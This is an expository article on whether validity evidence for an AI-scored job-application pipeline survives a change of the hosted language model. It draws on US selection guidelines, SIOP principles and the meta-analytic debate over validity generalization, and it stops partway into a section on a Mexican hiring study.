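# Whether a Validated AI Decision Pipeline Stays Valid After Its Model Is Replaced or Updated

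## What a validated AI decision pipeline is and how its model can change

Personnel selection is the part of hiring in which an employer uses tests, interviews or application forms to decide which applicants go forward. Before an employer relies on a selection procedure, psychologists in the field validate it by collecting evidence that the scores mean what the employer takes them to mean, most often that people who score higher go on to do the job better. Some employers now give part of the scoring to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read an application and return a rating. Often the employer rents access to the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs it on its own servers and can alter, replace or withdraw it. Validity evidence can take a year or more to gather, because it depends on how well new hires do the job,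 and the provider may change the model well within that time.

### A pipeline that scores job applications

A hypothetical employer hires customer-support staff through an ordinary AI screening process. Every quarter, 1,000 people send in written applications that describe their experience and include a draft reply to an angry customer. A hosted language model scores each application from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70.

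The decision pipeline is the whole procedure from application to invitation. The model produces the score, but other parts of the pipeline affect that score and what follows from it. The employer has written a prompt, which tells the model what to look for and how to award points. Software adds retrieved material to each prompt, in this case the current job description and two sample replies from the company's files. Settings also affect the output. Temperature, for example, controls how much chance enters into it. A small program then parses the model's answer to find the score. The pipeline applies a cutoff of 70, and a recruiter rereads a sample of the rejected applications and can reverse mistakes.

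Zhao and Wei (2026) also treat hiring systems as workflows of several stages in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review organized around 40 works on AI in recruitment. They warn that a score for the final output can hide failures in earlier stages. Such failures can occur even when the model rates applicants correctly. For example, suppose the parser records the last number in the model's response as the score. If the old model ended its responses in the form "Score: 74" and the new one uses "74 out of 100", the parser will now give every applicant 100.

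### What "validated" means for this pipeline

Psychologists no longer call a test simply valid or invalid. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that validity is an argument from accumulated evidence for one particular interpretation of scores. It applies to a use of the test, not to the test itself. So when the employer calls its pipeline validated, it should mean roughly that, for applicants to this support job, a score above 70 is good enough evidence of future performance to decide who gets an interview. That claim doesn't cover using the same scores to choose programmers. Even ranking the support applicants by score, instead of passing or failing them, may need stronger evidence.

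The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly, has long been the standard reference for US employers. The agencies accept criterion-related, content and construct evidence of validity. The professional counterpart is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

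Criterion-related evidence links scores to an outcome, the criterion. Our employer hires 150 people, waits a year, and compares their application scores with their supervisors' performance ratings. The correlation between the two, called the validity coefficient, is 0.25, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The agencies generally ask that the relation be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, which a coefficient of 0.25 easily is with 150 people but would not be with 50. They set no minimum coefficient, but they want safeguards to keep selection scores from influencing the ratings, because a supervisor who knows that a new hire scored 95 may rate that person more kindly. Everyone in the employer's study scored above 70, so it gives no direct evidence about the people the pipeline turned away. The employer could instead run a concurrent study, in which the pipeline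 scores applications written by current staff. This is faster, but current staff have already learned the job.

Content evidence shows that the procedure samples important parts of the work. For example, a task that asks for a reply to an angry customer has strong content evidence if a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do, confirms that such replies are a large part of support work. This evidence doesn't show whether the model gives points for the things that make a reply good.

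To provide construct evidence, the employer would show that the score measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as clear writing. Lin sets out a demanding version of this idea, in which the characteristic must be present and changes in it must cause changes in the score. To test this, the employer could have an editor make 100 applications clearer without making them longer and see whether their scores rise, then pad another 100 without making them clearer and see whether their scores stay the same.

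All of this presupposes reliability, which is consistency of scores. Lin distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is stability when the same measurement is repeated later, from parallel-forms reliability, which for a language model means stability across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. A person who takes a test twice may be tired the second time, but a stored application doesn't change, so if the pipeline gives it 74 on Monday and 66 on Thursday, the whole difference comes from the pipeline. Lin cites studies in which trivial edits to a prompt, such as extra spaces, altered punctuation or reordered examples, shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. SIOP's statement on the use of AI (2024) lists consistent scores on re-assessment among five minimum criteria for AI-based hiring assessments. Reliability alone proves little, though, since a pipeline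 that merely counted words would be perfectly reliable. Two models can also each be very consistent and still disagree about the same applicant.

The cutoff needs its own justification. The agencies say that cutoffs should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency". Our employer chose 70 because experienced supervisors read a batch of scored applications and found that the acceptable ones began at about that score. The number therefore has meaning only on the scale of the model that produced those scores.

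Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and they examine single steps, such as our employer's screening, mainly when the whole process shows adverse impact.

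A new model can change how many applicants clear the cutoff, and worsen adverse impact, without changing the validity coefficient. Suppose the 1,000 applicants fall into two groups of 500, and scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, around a mean of 61.5 in one group and 59 in the other. About 28.5 percent of the first group and 23.2 percent of the second clear the cutoff, a ratio of 0.81, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. A new model then marks every application exactly five points lower. Subtracting a constant changes neither the applicants' ranking nor the correlation between their scores and job performance. But invitations fall from about 260 to about 165, and the two rates fall to 18.4 and 14.3 percent, a ratio of 0.78, which fails the rule. With 500 people in each group, the gap between the rates is not statistically significant, so the agencies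 might let it pass. If the same rates held over four such quarters, the gap would be significant.

The drop below four-fifths also matters because the agencies regard a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or justified it in another permitted way. They do not require an employer to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact. A change of model can therefore oblige an employer to produce validity evidence just when its old evidence has become doubtful.

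The legal standing of these rules is changing. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that the reading of civil rights law behind the *Uniform Guidelines* is unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the four agencies, planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact. The guidelines' measurement concepts also apply regardless of who enforces them, since an employer with no legal duty would still want to know whether its scores predict anything.

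### How the model can change

The employer's software selects the hosted model by a name called the model identifier. Some identifiers are pinned to one version, while others are aliases that the provider points to newer versions as they come out.

In a serving change, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. This can still cause a wrong decision. Suppose a new safety filter blocks any application whose draft reply quotes the customer's threats. The parser finds no number in the refusal and records a zero, so an applicant who did the exercise conscientiously gets no interview.

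A model replacement goes further, because a different model now does the scoring. The model's name can stay the same if an alias is pointed to a new model or the provider redirects requests. The provider may also retire a model, forcing the employer to migrate to a successor. Or the employer may choose to switch, perhaps because a smaller model costs a tenth as much and seems to do equally well on the few applications tested.

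| Change | Who decides | Identifier | Can it be silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving change | Provider | Same | Yes, even with a pinned identifier |
| Replacement behind the same name | Provider | Same | Yes |
| Forced migration after retirement | Provider ends the old model; employer picks the new one | New | No, unless the provider redirects the old name to a successor |
| Switch to a cheaper model | Employer | New | No, unless a software vendor runs the pipeline and makes the switch |

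*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) makes the same main distinction, between what it calls version drift and product drift. It observes that in both cases the auditor keeps using the same model name, and nothing in the model's response reveals a change. These changes are not rare. Facchini audited four models for bias in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the access route used in the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name but no longer behaved as the audit had recorded.

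So an unchanged name is poor evidence of an unchanged model. The four agencies addressed a similar problem in 1978, when they ruled out assuming that a procedure is valid based on its name or descriptive label. An employer can avoid most of the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. The employer then decides when the model changes, which is why Facchini leaves such systems out of the analysis.

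Validity evidence can also become outdated while the pipeline stays the same. Applicants may start drafting their answers with a language model, so that clear prose no longer distinguishes them. The job may move from email to telephone. The agencies named such shifts in the labor market and the job as reasons to review an old study, though they added that there are "no absolutes" in judging when a study is outdated. To check whether the pipeline itself has changed, the employer can periodically rescore a fixed set of old applications. If those scores move by more than their usual run-to-run variation, something in the pipeline has changed. If they hold steady while the average score of incoming applications rises, the employer should look for a change in its applicants. A change in the job may not affect either the rescored applications or the incoming average, and may appear only later as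 a weaker link between scores and performance ratings.

### Which conclusions are in doubt after a change

A new model does not necessarily invalidate all of the earlier validation. The job analysis and the finding that replying to customers is a central part of the job did not involve the model. The supervisors' ratings are no better or worse a measure of performance than before. If the job and the applicants are the same, the evidence for these conclusions still applies.

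Others rest on the scores of the old model: that the pipeline is reliable, that its scores follow clarity more than length, that 70 marks acceptable work, that the selection rates of the two groups stay within four-fifths of each other, and that scores correlate with performance at r = 0.25. Showing that the two models largely agree is weaker evidence that these still hold than one might expect. Suppose old and new scores correlate at ρ = 0.9 across the same people. If the new model's departures from the old one are unrelated to performance, the new scores correlate with performance at ρ × r, or about 0.23, which is only slightly lower than before. But the two correlations alone show only that the new coefficient lies within ρr ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − r²)), which here runs from about −0.20 to 0.65. The extremes are unlikely, but to exclude them the employer has to know something about the cases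 on which the models differ, either from an argument about how both produce their scores or from performance data, for instance by rescoring the stored applications of its 150 hires.

After each kind of change, the question is therefore which conclusions of the original validation still have support and which need new evidence before the employer relies on them again. This is narrower than asking whether the pipeline is "still valid". Personnel psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, in which the test stays the same and the workplace changes.

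## How personnel psychology carries validity evidence to a new setting

In a hypothetical example, a hospital billing office with 40 clerks wants to use a clerical aptitude test in hiring. Applicants compare account numbers, sort records and do short sums. An insurance company gave the test to 180 of its own clerks, and their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at r = 0.28. The hospital could repeat the study, but with only 40 people, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Even if the test worked as well at the hospital as at the insurer, the hospital's study would probably not find a significant correlation.

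Small employers often need to rely on validity evidence from elsewhere. SIOP's *Principles* (fifth edition, 2018) describes three strategies for doing so: transportability, synthetic validity and meta-analysis. Each requires existing evidence that a test works and an argument that this evidence applies to the new job. SIOP considers the *Principles* applicable to hiring procedures that use AI, so an employer with a language model in its pipeline would start with the same three strategies.

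### Transportability: moving one study to a new employer

To transport the insurer's evidence, the hospital first checks the insurer's study for flaws, such as supervisors knowing the clerks' test scores when they rated them, because any flaw would also weaken the evidence at the hospital. It then compares the two jobs. SIOP treats their comparability as the main consideration and mentions that similar working conditions and similar applicants may also matter.

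Jobs can be comparable in what people do or in what the work requires of them. A billing clerk who checks invoices and a pharmacy assistant who checks labels do different things, but both have to notice small discrepancies quickly. Under the *Principles*, an employer could use that shared requirement to argue for using a test from one job in the other.

If the argument succeeds, the hospital may conclude that the test predicts performance about as well there as it did at the insurer. This conclusion is rough because the insurer's correlation of 0.28, based on 180 clerks, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.41, and because the two jobs may differ in ways nobody noticed.

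### Synthetic validity: building an estimate from parts of a job

Suppose the hospital's clerks spend half their time checking records and half explaining bills to patients by phone, and no employer has studied the test in such a job. The hospital then can't use transportability, but it may still be able to use synthetic validity, which SIOP treats together with job component validity.

A job analyst first divides work into components, such as checking records and handling calls. Researchers then measure how well test scores predict performance on each component, in one job or in several jobs that share it. For a new job, the analyst works out which components it contains and how much each one counts, and the researchers combine the results. Let rᵢ be the test's correlation with performance on component i, wᵢ the weight of that component, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between performance on components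 i and j. If performance on every component is in standard units, the test's correlation with overall performance is

Σ wᵢrᵢ / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ)

For example, the test might correlate at 0.30 with checking records and at 0.10 with handling calls, while performance on the two components correlates at 0.4. If both count equally, the estimate for the whole job is 0.40 / √2.8, or about 0.24. If calls count three times as much as records, the estimate falls to 0.17, so the test is less useful in a job that consists mostly of phone calls.

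The hospital can thus get an estimate for a job that nobody has studied, provided that each component is comparable across jobs. The estimate requires separate performance ratings for each component, but supervisors who like a clerk tend to rate that person highly on everything, which can hide real differences between the components.

The components in this method are parts of the job, not parts of the test, so an employer can't use it to validate a model, a prompt and a cutoff separately and then add up the results. The formula takes one set of scores as given and relates it to several kinds of performance. In a decision pipeline, the parts determine the scores together, so a prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with another.

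### Meta-analysis: pooling many studies

When different employers study the same kind of test, their validity coefficients often vary widely. Psychologists used to conclude from this that every employer needed its own study. Later meta-analyses have shown that in some domains much of this variation may be a statistical artifact, according to the chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American associations for education research, psychology and measurement. Some of the variation comes from small samples, and some from differences between studies in the range of test scores or the reliability of performance ratings.

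Chance alone can make validity coefficients differ widely between studies. Suppose 20 employers each study the same test on 70 people, and the true coefficient is 0.25 everywhere. About 95 percent of the coefficients they observe will lie between 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half will not be statistically significant. Someone who read these studies one at a time would think that the test worked for some employers and failed for others.

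A meta-analyst estimates how much variance chance should produce and subtracts it from the observed variance. For studies of n people with an average coefficient r̄, chance should produce a variance of roughly (1 − r̄²)² / (n − 1), which in this case is 0.0127. If the observed coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.14, their variance is 0.0196. Subtracting leaves 0.0069, a standard deviation of about 0.08, for real differences between employers and for other artifacts. If the true coefficients follow a bell curve, nine employers in ten can expect a true coefficient above 0.14.

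Analysts often also correct for unreliable performance ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25 / √0.6, or 0.32. The corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict perfectly measured performance, not how well it would predict the ratings an employer's own supervisors give.

According to *Validity*, a large database gives a strong basis for applying such results to a new employer if it represents the employer's situation and its corrected coefficients form a clear and consistent pattern. A small local study may then add little or even mislead, so the hospital shouldn't abandon the test because of a disappointing result from its 40 clerks. Local evidence is worth relatively more when the database is small, its findings are inconsistent, or the employer's situation is very different from those it covers.

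Meta-analysis is also the only one of SIOP's strategies that routinely lets the test itself vary. According to *Validity*, the pooled studies may differ in such things as the job, the criterion, the people tested, the period, and how they measure the characteristic that is supposed to predict performance. So an employer may be able to draw a conclusion about a test that appears in none of the studies, if it can show that the test belongs to the type they cover.

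This is hard to show for a language model. SIOP notes in the *Principles* that results are easier to interpret when the pooled studies measure a common characteristic, such as accuracy in clerical checking, than when they share only a method. Two job interviews, for instance, may assess entirely different things. "Scored by a language model" also describes a method. A meta-analysis of tests of written communication would help our support employer only if the employer had evidence that its model's scores measure written communication, and it would need that evidence for the new model too.

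### Borrowing a study under the Uniform Guidelines

SIOP's advice leaves much to professional judgment. The federal agencies set more specific conditions in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the government moved to abandon in 2026. A statement for SIOP's task force on the EEOC's website describes much of the *Principles* as aligned with the guidelines, but the agencies ask for more than SIOP does on the similarity of jobs.

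Section 7 of the guidelines covers studies conducted by others, and 7A leaves responsibility with the employer that uses the test. Publishers have a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, but before buying a test, the employer must make sure that the evidence exists and that the publisher will provide it if needed.

Under 7B, the hospital can rely on the insurer's criterion-related study if it meets three conditions.

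**Validity evidence.** The study has to meet the agencies' technical standards and clearly show that the test is valid. With 180 clerks, any coefficient above about 0.15 is statistically significant, and the insurer's is well above that. The hospital also has to check what the insurer's supervisors rated. If they mainly rated punctuality, the coefficient is weak evidence that the test predicts accurate work. The people in the study should resemble normal applicants as closely as feasible. The insurer tested current staff, so the hospital should ask whether those clerks had learned the tested skills on the job.

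**Job similarity.** The hospital has to show, with job analyses of both jobs, that people in them perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". Suppose the two employers give their clerks and supervisors the same list of 60 tasks and ask how often each task occurs and how much it matters. Twenty tasks turn out to be major at the insurer and 22 at the hospital, and 18 of these are major at both. The hospital's other four all involve explaining bills by phone.

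The agencies set no minimum percentage. The hospital has a good case if phone calls take up a tenth of its clerks' week, but probably not if they take up half, in which case it would have to run its own study or try a synthetic estimate. SIOP might accept the shared need for careful checking as an argument for transportability, but that would not satisfy 7B without similar work behaviors. The shared job title, "billing clerk", would not help either.

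The agencies consider a test unfair if one group scores lower than another and the difference does not correspond to a difference in job performance. The borrowed research should check for such unfairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the hospital's labor market. The insurer compared men with women and white clerks with Black clerks. However, it employed few Hispanic clerks, and a third of the hospital's applicants are Hispanic.

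The hospital has only 13 Hispanic clerks, too few to fill this gap. The agencies therefore let it use the insurer's study until research elsewhere shows the test to be unfair or the hospital can conduct a fairness study and act on the results. They still require the evidence of validity and the similarity of the jobs.

Even with all three conditions met, 7D bars an employer from relying on a borrowed study that involved other variables likely to affect validity significantly. The agencies don't list these variables. In our example, the insurer's clerks took the test in a supervised room, but the hospital wants applicants to take it at home, where they can use a calculator or an AI chatbot. That could easily change what the scores measure. The hospital can avoid the problem by supervising the test as the insurer did. Otherwise it must do its own study or follow the agencies' rules for unvalidated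 procedures, which generally require removing the adverse impact or justifying the test in another lawful way.

The hospital now has reasonable evidence that test scores predict clerical performance among its applicants, but it still has no cutoff. The insurer may reject everyone who scores below 60 because its claims are unusually complicated, while the hospital has to set a cutoff that fits what it normally expects of a competent clerk. The hospital also has to track its own selection rates. With a dozen hires a year, it may have too little data to show reliably whether there is adverse impact. The agencies may then consider results from another employer that used the test in the same way and in similar circumstances.

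Under Section 7C, if a study covering more than one branch of an organization meets the technical standards, the organization needs no separate evidence for each branch unless the branches differ in ways likely to affect validity significantly. Section 8B applies the same rule to employers that conduct a study together.

Pooled data can be misleading, though. Suppose the insurer's 180 clerks came equally from two branches. One branch's clerks scored 1.25 standard deviations higher on the test, and their lenient manager also gave them ratings 1.25 standard deviations higher. The combined data would show a correlation of 0.28 even if test scores had nothing to do with ratings within each branch. The agencies ask researchers who combine samples to make sure the samples are comparable in the work people do, in time on the job where that matters, and in other relevant respects, or to account for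 the differences in the study. Before using the 0.28, the hospital should ask the insurer for the correlation within each branch.

### When a study becomes outdated or is incomplete

Under 5K, once the hospital has shown that its test is valid as "a particular selection procedure," it needs no additional studies until the old one is due for review. To decide when that is, the hospital considers all the circumstances of the study. The agencies list the validation strategy and any changes in the labor market and the job among these circumstances, but not changes in the test itself.

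An employer that has replaced its model can rely on 5K only for the particular procedure that it validated. If the new model turns the pipeline into a different procedure, the old study doesn't cover it, even if the employer finished that study last month. If the procedure is still the same, the employer might argue that "all circumstances" includes the model, so that the change is one factor to weigh among others. Despite the omission, then, the employer has to either consider the new model when it reviews the old study or validate the pipeline as a new procedure.

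The recordkeeping rules have the same gap. A report on a commercially available test has to identify it by title, form and publisher. For a printed test, those details are enough to find the same questions and answer key years later. The equivalent details for a hosted model might be the provider and the model identifier, but if the identifier is an alias, they don't show which model produced the scores.

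Under 5E, employers should administer and score selection procedures under standardized conditions. For a printed test, that means equal time and the same answer key for everyone. If a provider replaces a model halfway through a hiring round, applicants for the same jobs get scores from different models, which is a problem even if the new model is better. An employer that controls the timing can finish the round with the old model or rescore all the applications with the new one.

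A better alternative can also prompt a review. Under 3B, an employer that learns of another procedure with a smaller adverse impact should investigate it if strong evidence from the same job under similar conditions shows it to be valid. A newer model could be such an alternative, but it would first need its own evidence, and a newly released model is unlikely to have any from the job in question.

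Under 5J, employers may keep using a procedure while they collect missing evidence of its validity if they already have substantial evidence and, where feasible, a study in progress that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. If that study fails to show validity, 5J gives them no legal defense. After a model change, an employer could use 5J only if its old study counts as substantial evidence for the new scores, which is in doubt.

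9A never accepts any of these as evidence of validity: a procedure's name, its general reputation or that of its publisher, promotional literature, data on how often people use the procedure, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers or consultants. A provider's announcement that its new model is smarter than the old one would be promotional literature. A benchmark result is empirical, so 9A might not exclude it, but a high score on mathematics problems is not evidence that a model can recognize a good support worker.

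The provisions make different assumptions about what stays the same:

| Provision | What may differ | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, borrowed studies | Employer, location and staff | The test and the major work behaviors |
| 7C, studies of several units | Branch or department | The test, and anything about the units likely to affect validity significantly |
| 7D, other variables | Details with little effect on validity | Conditions likely to affect validity significantly |
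| 5K, older studies | Date, and to some extent the job and labor market | The particular selection procedure |
| 5J, interim use | Amount of evidence so far | The procedure under study |
| 9A, no assumption of validity | Not applicable | Nothing; the same name or publisher is not evidence of validity |

Under section 5A, the agencies would evaluate new validation strategies as the profession came to accept them, which leaves room for synthetic validity and meta-analysis. But the rules on borrowing validity evidence concern a test that someone has already studied, and they give no procedure for showing that an altered test is close enough to the original.

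### Revised tests and changed algorithms

Test publishers face this question whenever they revise a test. Suppose the publisher of the clerical test replaces a third of the questions and keeps the title. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, it should tell users what it has changed, how it has adjusted the score scale and how comparable the old and new scores are. If it has substantially changed the test's specifications, it should report scores on a new scale or warn users that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

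The publisher can compare the scores by giving both editions to the same people. If those who score 60 on the old edition typically score 54 on the new one, the hospital has a reason to lower its cutoff from 60 to 54. The new cutoff would be about as hard to reach as the old one, but this doesn't show that the new questions measure the same ability. Harder arithmetic could lower the typical score by about six points and also favor clerks who are good at sums over those who are good at checking records.

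Pearson, a test publisher, notes that the *Standards* give no guidance on when to move to a new edition. The *Standards* do advise revising a test's specifications when new research, significant changes in the subject matter or newly recommended conditions of use may make interpretations of the scores less valid. Pearson discusses the question for intelligence tests, on which average scores in the United States have risen by about 0.33 points a year, or about three points over ten years. In that case the test has stayed the same while the population has changed, as in the agencies' rule on outdated studies.

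In our support employer's pipeline, by contrast, applicants still describe their experience and answer the same angry customer, but a different model now judges what they write. The closest equivalent in the *Standards* may therefore be a change of human raters. According to *Validity*, relevant evidence includes whether judges apply the intended criteria and ignore irrelevant features, such as handwriting when judging an essay's content. When validation depends on raters' judgments, the researchers should report the raters' qualifications, their training and how closely they agreed.

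An employer that replaced its experienced raters would have the new raters score some of the same essays and see where the scores differed, because the old raters' agreement would not be enough to support the new raters' scores. This comparison is easier with language models, because a model can rescore 1,000 stored applications in an afternoon, without fatigue or memory of its earlier scores.

The same chapter also covers tests altered for a particular group. If the alteration changes what the test measures, the altered test needs its own validity evidence. The chapter's example is a test adapted for people with a disability, but the reasoning also applies to a change of scorer. If the old model gave higher scores for clear explanations and the new one gives higher scores for a friendly tone, the employer has a new measure, even though applicants do the same task.

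For automated scoring of complex answers, the *Standards* call for documentation of what responses at each score level are like, and of the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. This documentation would be useful when a model changes. If the employer had kept 50 applications that the old model scored around 80, with notes on what they had in common, it could check whether applications the new model scores around 80 have the same strengths. Without such a record, it could still compare the two models' scores but would find it harder to explain why they differ.

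Users should also learn enough about the conditions of a validity study to judge whether its results apply to them. *Validity* mentions conditions such as the examiners' training and other characteristics, how people take the test, and anything that may have changed since the researchers collected their evidence. For a pipeline, it would be reasonable to add the model version, the prompt and the settings. If a vendor reports only that its "AI assessment" has a validity coefficient of 0.25, customers can't tell whether that figure still applies.

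SIOP's *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection* (2023) addresses AI more directly. The statement on the EEOC's website describes it as a supplement to the *Principles* that explains how existing professional requirements for employment tests apply to AI-based assessments. Changed algorithms are therefore subject to the same general requirements as other tests. SIOP's minimum criteria include consistent scores on re-assessment and documentation of all steps and decisions so that others can verify and audit them.

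Consistency here should extend across model replacements as well as repeated calls to the same model. If someone applies in March and again in September with an equally good application, replacing the model in between shouldn't change whether they get an interview. The documentation would let an auditor check whether it did, but only if the employer had recorded which model produced each score. The criteria do not specify how much an algorithm may change before an employer has to validate it again.

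The next edition of the *Standards* may deal with this more explicitly. AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024, in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025), members of the National Council on Measurement in Education recommended that the new edition address AI, machine learning and automation. The committee was still at work in 2026, when AERA and NCME held a joint session on major changes it proposed to the chapters on test development, administration, scoring and documentation. Revisions are slow. The current edition, from 2014, replaced one that NCME's *Testing Standards* dates to 1999. Until the committee finishes, employers have to apply the 2014 rules on revised tests, raters and automated scoring to models that may change several times a year.

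## Field studies of whether validity carries over between employers

From about 1925 until the 1970s, most personnel psychologists would have told the hospital in our example not to borrow the insurer's study. They took the widely varying coefficients as proof that a test's validity was specific to each workplace, a view known as situational specificity. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) recount in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* that psychologists believed apparently identical jobs differed in ways that affected the test but were too subtle for a job analysis to detect reliably. If they were right, the hospital could not learn whether the test would work for its own clerks by comparing task lists with the insurer.

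### How much of the variation is chance

In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed a simpler explanation, that most of the variation came from the statistical artifacts described earlier, above all small samples. DeGeest and Schmidt cite 16 studies of a clerical test, each with 30 to 323 people. The coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant, but sampling error accounted for 98 percent of their variance.

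The share is often smaller. In the earlier example of studies with 70 people each and an average coefficient of 0.25, suppose the observed standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.14. Subtracting the variance expected from chance would leave a standard deviation of about 0.10. Chance would explain a little over half of the variance. The rest would still matter to an employer, because true coefficients of 0.15 and 0.35 would both be common.

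The remainder is uncertain when there are few studies. Even if 20 studies of this size all had the same true coefficient, the standard deviation of their results would usually be between 0.08 and 0.15. An observed standard deviation of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of real differences between employers if it comes from 20 studies, but strong evidence if it comes from 200.

Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984), in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, meta-analyzed 366 validity coefficients from two leading journals. The average was 0.28, and sampling error explained only 8 percent of the variance. They concluded that even in narrower groups of studies, it did not explain much more than 25 percent, whereas Schmidt and Hunter had usually reported between 50 and 100 percent.

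This percentage is weak evidence against Schmidt and Hunter because it is a poor measure of how much validity really varies. The samples in this collection averaged 638 people, and one had 68,616. Chance produces little variance in samples that large, so it can explain only a small share of the total. The variation that chance doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 0.13, not much more than the 0.10 in the example above, where chance explained over half of the variance. The 366 coefficients also mix personality tests with work samples, and sales jobs with management.

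Narrower comparisons are more informative. Schmitt and colleagues had 25 coefficients relating tests of general mental ability to performance ratings. These averaged 0.22, and the unexplained standard deviation was again about 0.10. They also had 28 coefficients relating biodata questionnaires, which ask about people's background and experience, to staff turnover. These averaged 0.21, with an unexplained standard deviation of 0.12. If the true values follow a bell curve, nine employers in ten could expect a biodata questionnaire to have a coefficient above about 0.06. It would nearly always predict turnover at least slightly, but at some employers too weakly to be of much use.

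### What it means for validity to generalize

Much of the later dispute comes from confusing two claims that Schmidt et al. (1993) separate. The weaker claim is that a test will have some useful validity for the same job at a new employer, which can be true even when artifacts explain only part of the variation in validity. Fewer psychologists have accepted the stronger claim, that artifacts explain all of the variation and the true coefficient is therefore the same everywhere.

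Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, examined 741 sets of pooled results from 24 meta-analytic articles. When they divided studies into more specific groups, for instance by type of job or test, the unexplained variance fell by 73 percent on average, which suggests that it was not all leftover error. Only 4.6 percent of the sets met their standards for generalizing a result. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017) replied that the criticism rested on a misunderstanding. They said validity generalization means that most employers will get a positive and useful coefficient, not that every employer will get the average one.

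Both sides can be right. An employer deciding whether to adopt a clerical test may only need to know that it will probably help, but an employer replacing a model already has a working procedure and wants to know whether the new one is about as good. If the coefficient fell from 0.25 to 0.10, the pipeline would still have some validity but would have lost more than half of its predictive power.

### The dispute over corrected averages

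Schmidt and Hunter's method also raises the average coefficient, by correcting for range restriction. A validity study includes only people who got the job, and their scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do, which lowers the correlation. If U is the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation in the study, the usual correction for an observed correlation r is

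rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Our support employer hired only people who scored above 70, so the scores in its study probably vary about half as much as all applicants' scores. With U = 2, its coefficient of 0.25 rises to 0.46. If it had tested current staff hired before the pipeline existed, their scores might vary almost as much as applicants' scores do. With U = 1.1, a coefficient of 0.25 rises only to 0.27.

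In 2022, and again in a less technical article in 2023, Sackett et al. argued that meta-analysts had for decades taken U from studies of applicants and used it to correct the results of all studies, although about 80 percent of studies tested current staff. Without the corrections they considered unjustified, many accepted estimates fell. The estimate for cognitive ability tests, long thought to be the best single predictor of job performance, fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century puts it at 0.23. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, now have the highest average, at 0.42.

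Defenders of the older corrections reply that the scores of current staff are also restricted in range, because employers selected these people, the worst performers have often left, and the best have been promoted. In the large US Employment Service database behind the estimate for cognitive ability, test scores varied less among the workers studied than in the whole working population. They add that leaving out a needed correction produces an estimate known to be too low, so it is not the cautious choice. DeGeest and Schmidt, following the older approach, put the validity of cognitive ability at 0.39 for unskilled jobs and 0.74 for the most demanding ones.

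Sackett et al. accept that range restriction can be large in studies of current staff, but only when the original hiring procedure correlates above 0.70 with the test and the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants. They think such conditions are rare. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they endorse correcting a study when the necessary information exists. The defenders also point out that studies of applicants and of current staff give similar coefficients, citing Schmitt and colleagues. But those figures fit Sackett et al.'s position at least as well. The average coefficient was 0.34 for current staff and 0.26 for applicants whom employers had hired partly on the test, as one would expect if restriction is worse in the second group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of studies used different tests.

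An employer that wants to borrow validity evidence has more reason to care about how much validity varies than about its average. Sackett et al. estimate a wide spread for structured interviews, with 80 percent of true coefficients between 0.18 and 0.66. One reason they give is that "structured interview" covers procedures of very different content and quality. A cautious employer might prefer biodata scored from past outcomes, which has a lower average (0.38) but an 80 percent interval that starts higher, at 0.26. Sackett et al. also say that a local study is still valuable when a meta-analysis is available.

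### One questionnaire at three Mexican employers

All of these studies kept the test and changed the employer. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) makes it possible to do the reverse. It uses data from a hiring platform whose clients include a consumer goods company (Firm A), a coffeehouse chain (Firm B) and a clothing retailer (Firm C) in Mexico. Applicants at all three answer the same 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. They rate statements about, for example, following rules or staying calm with difficult colleagues.

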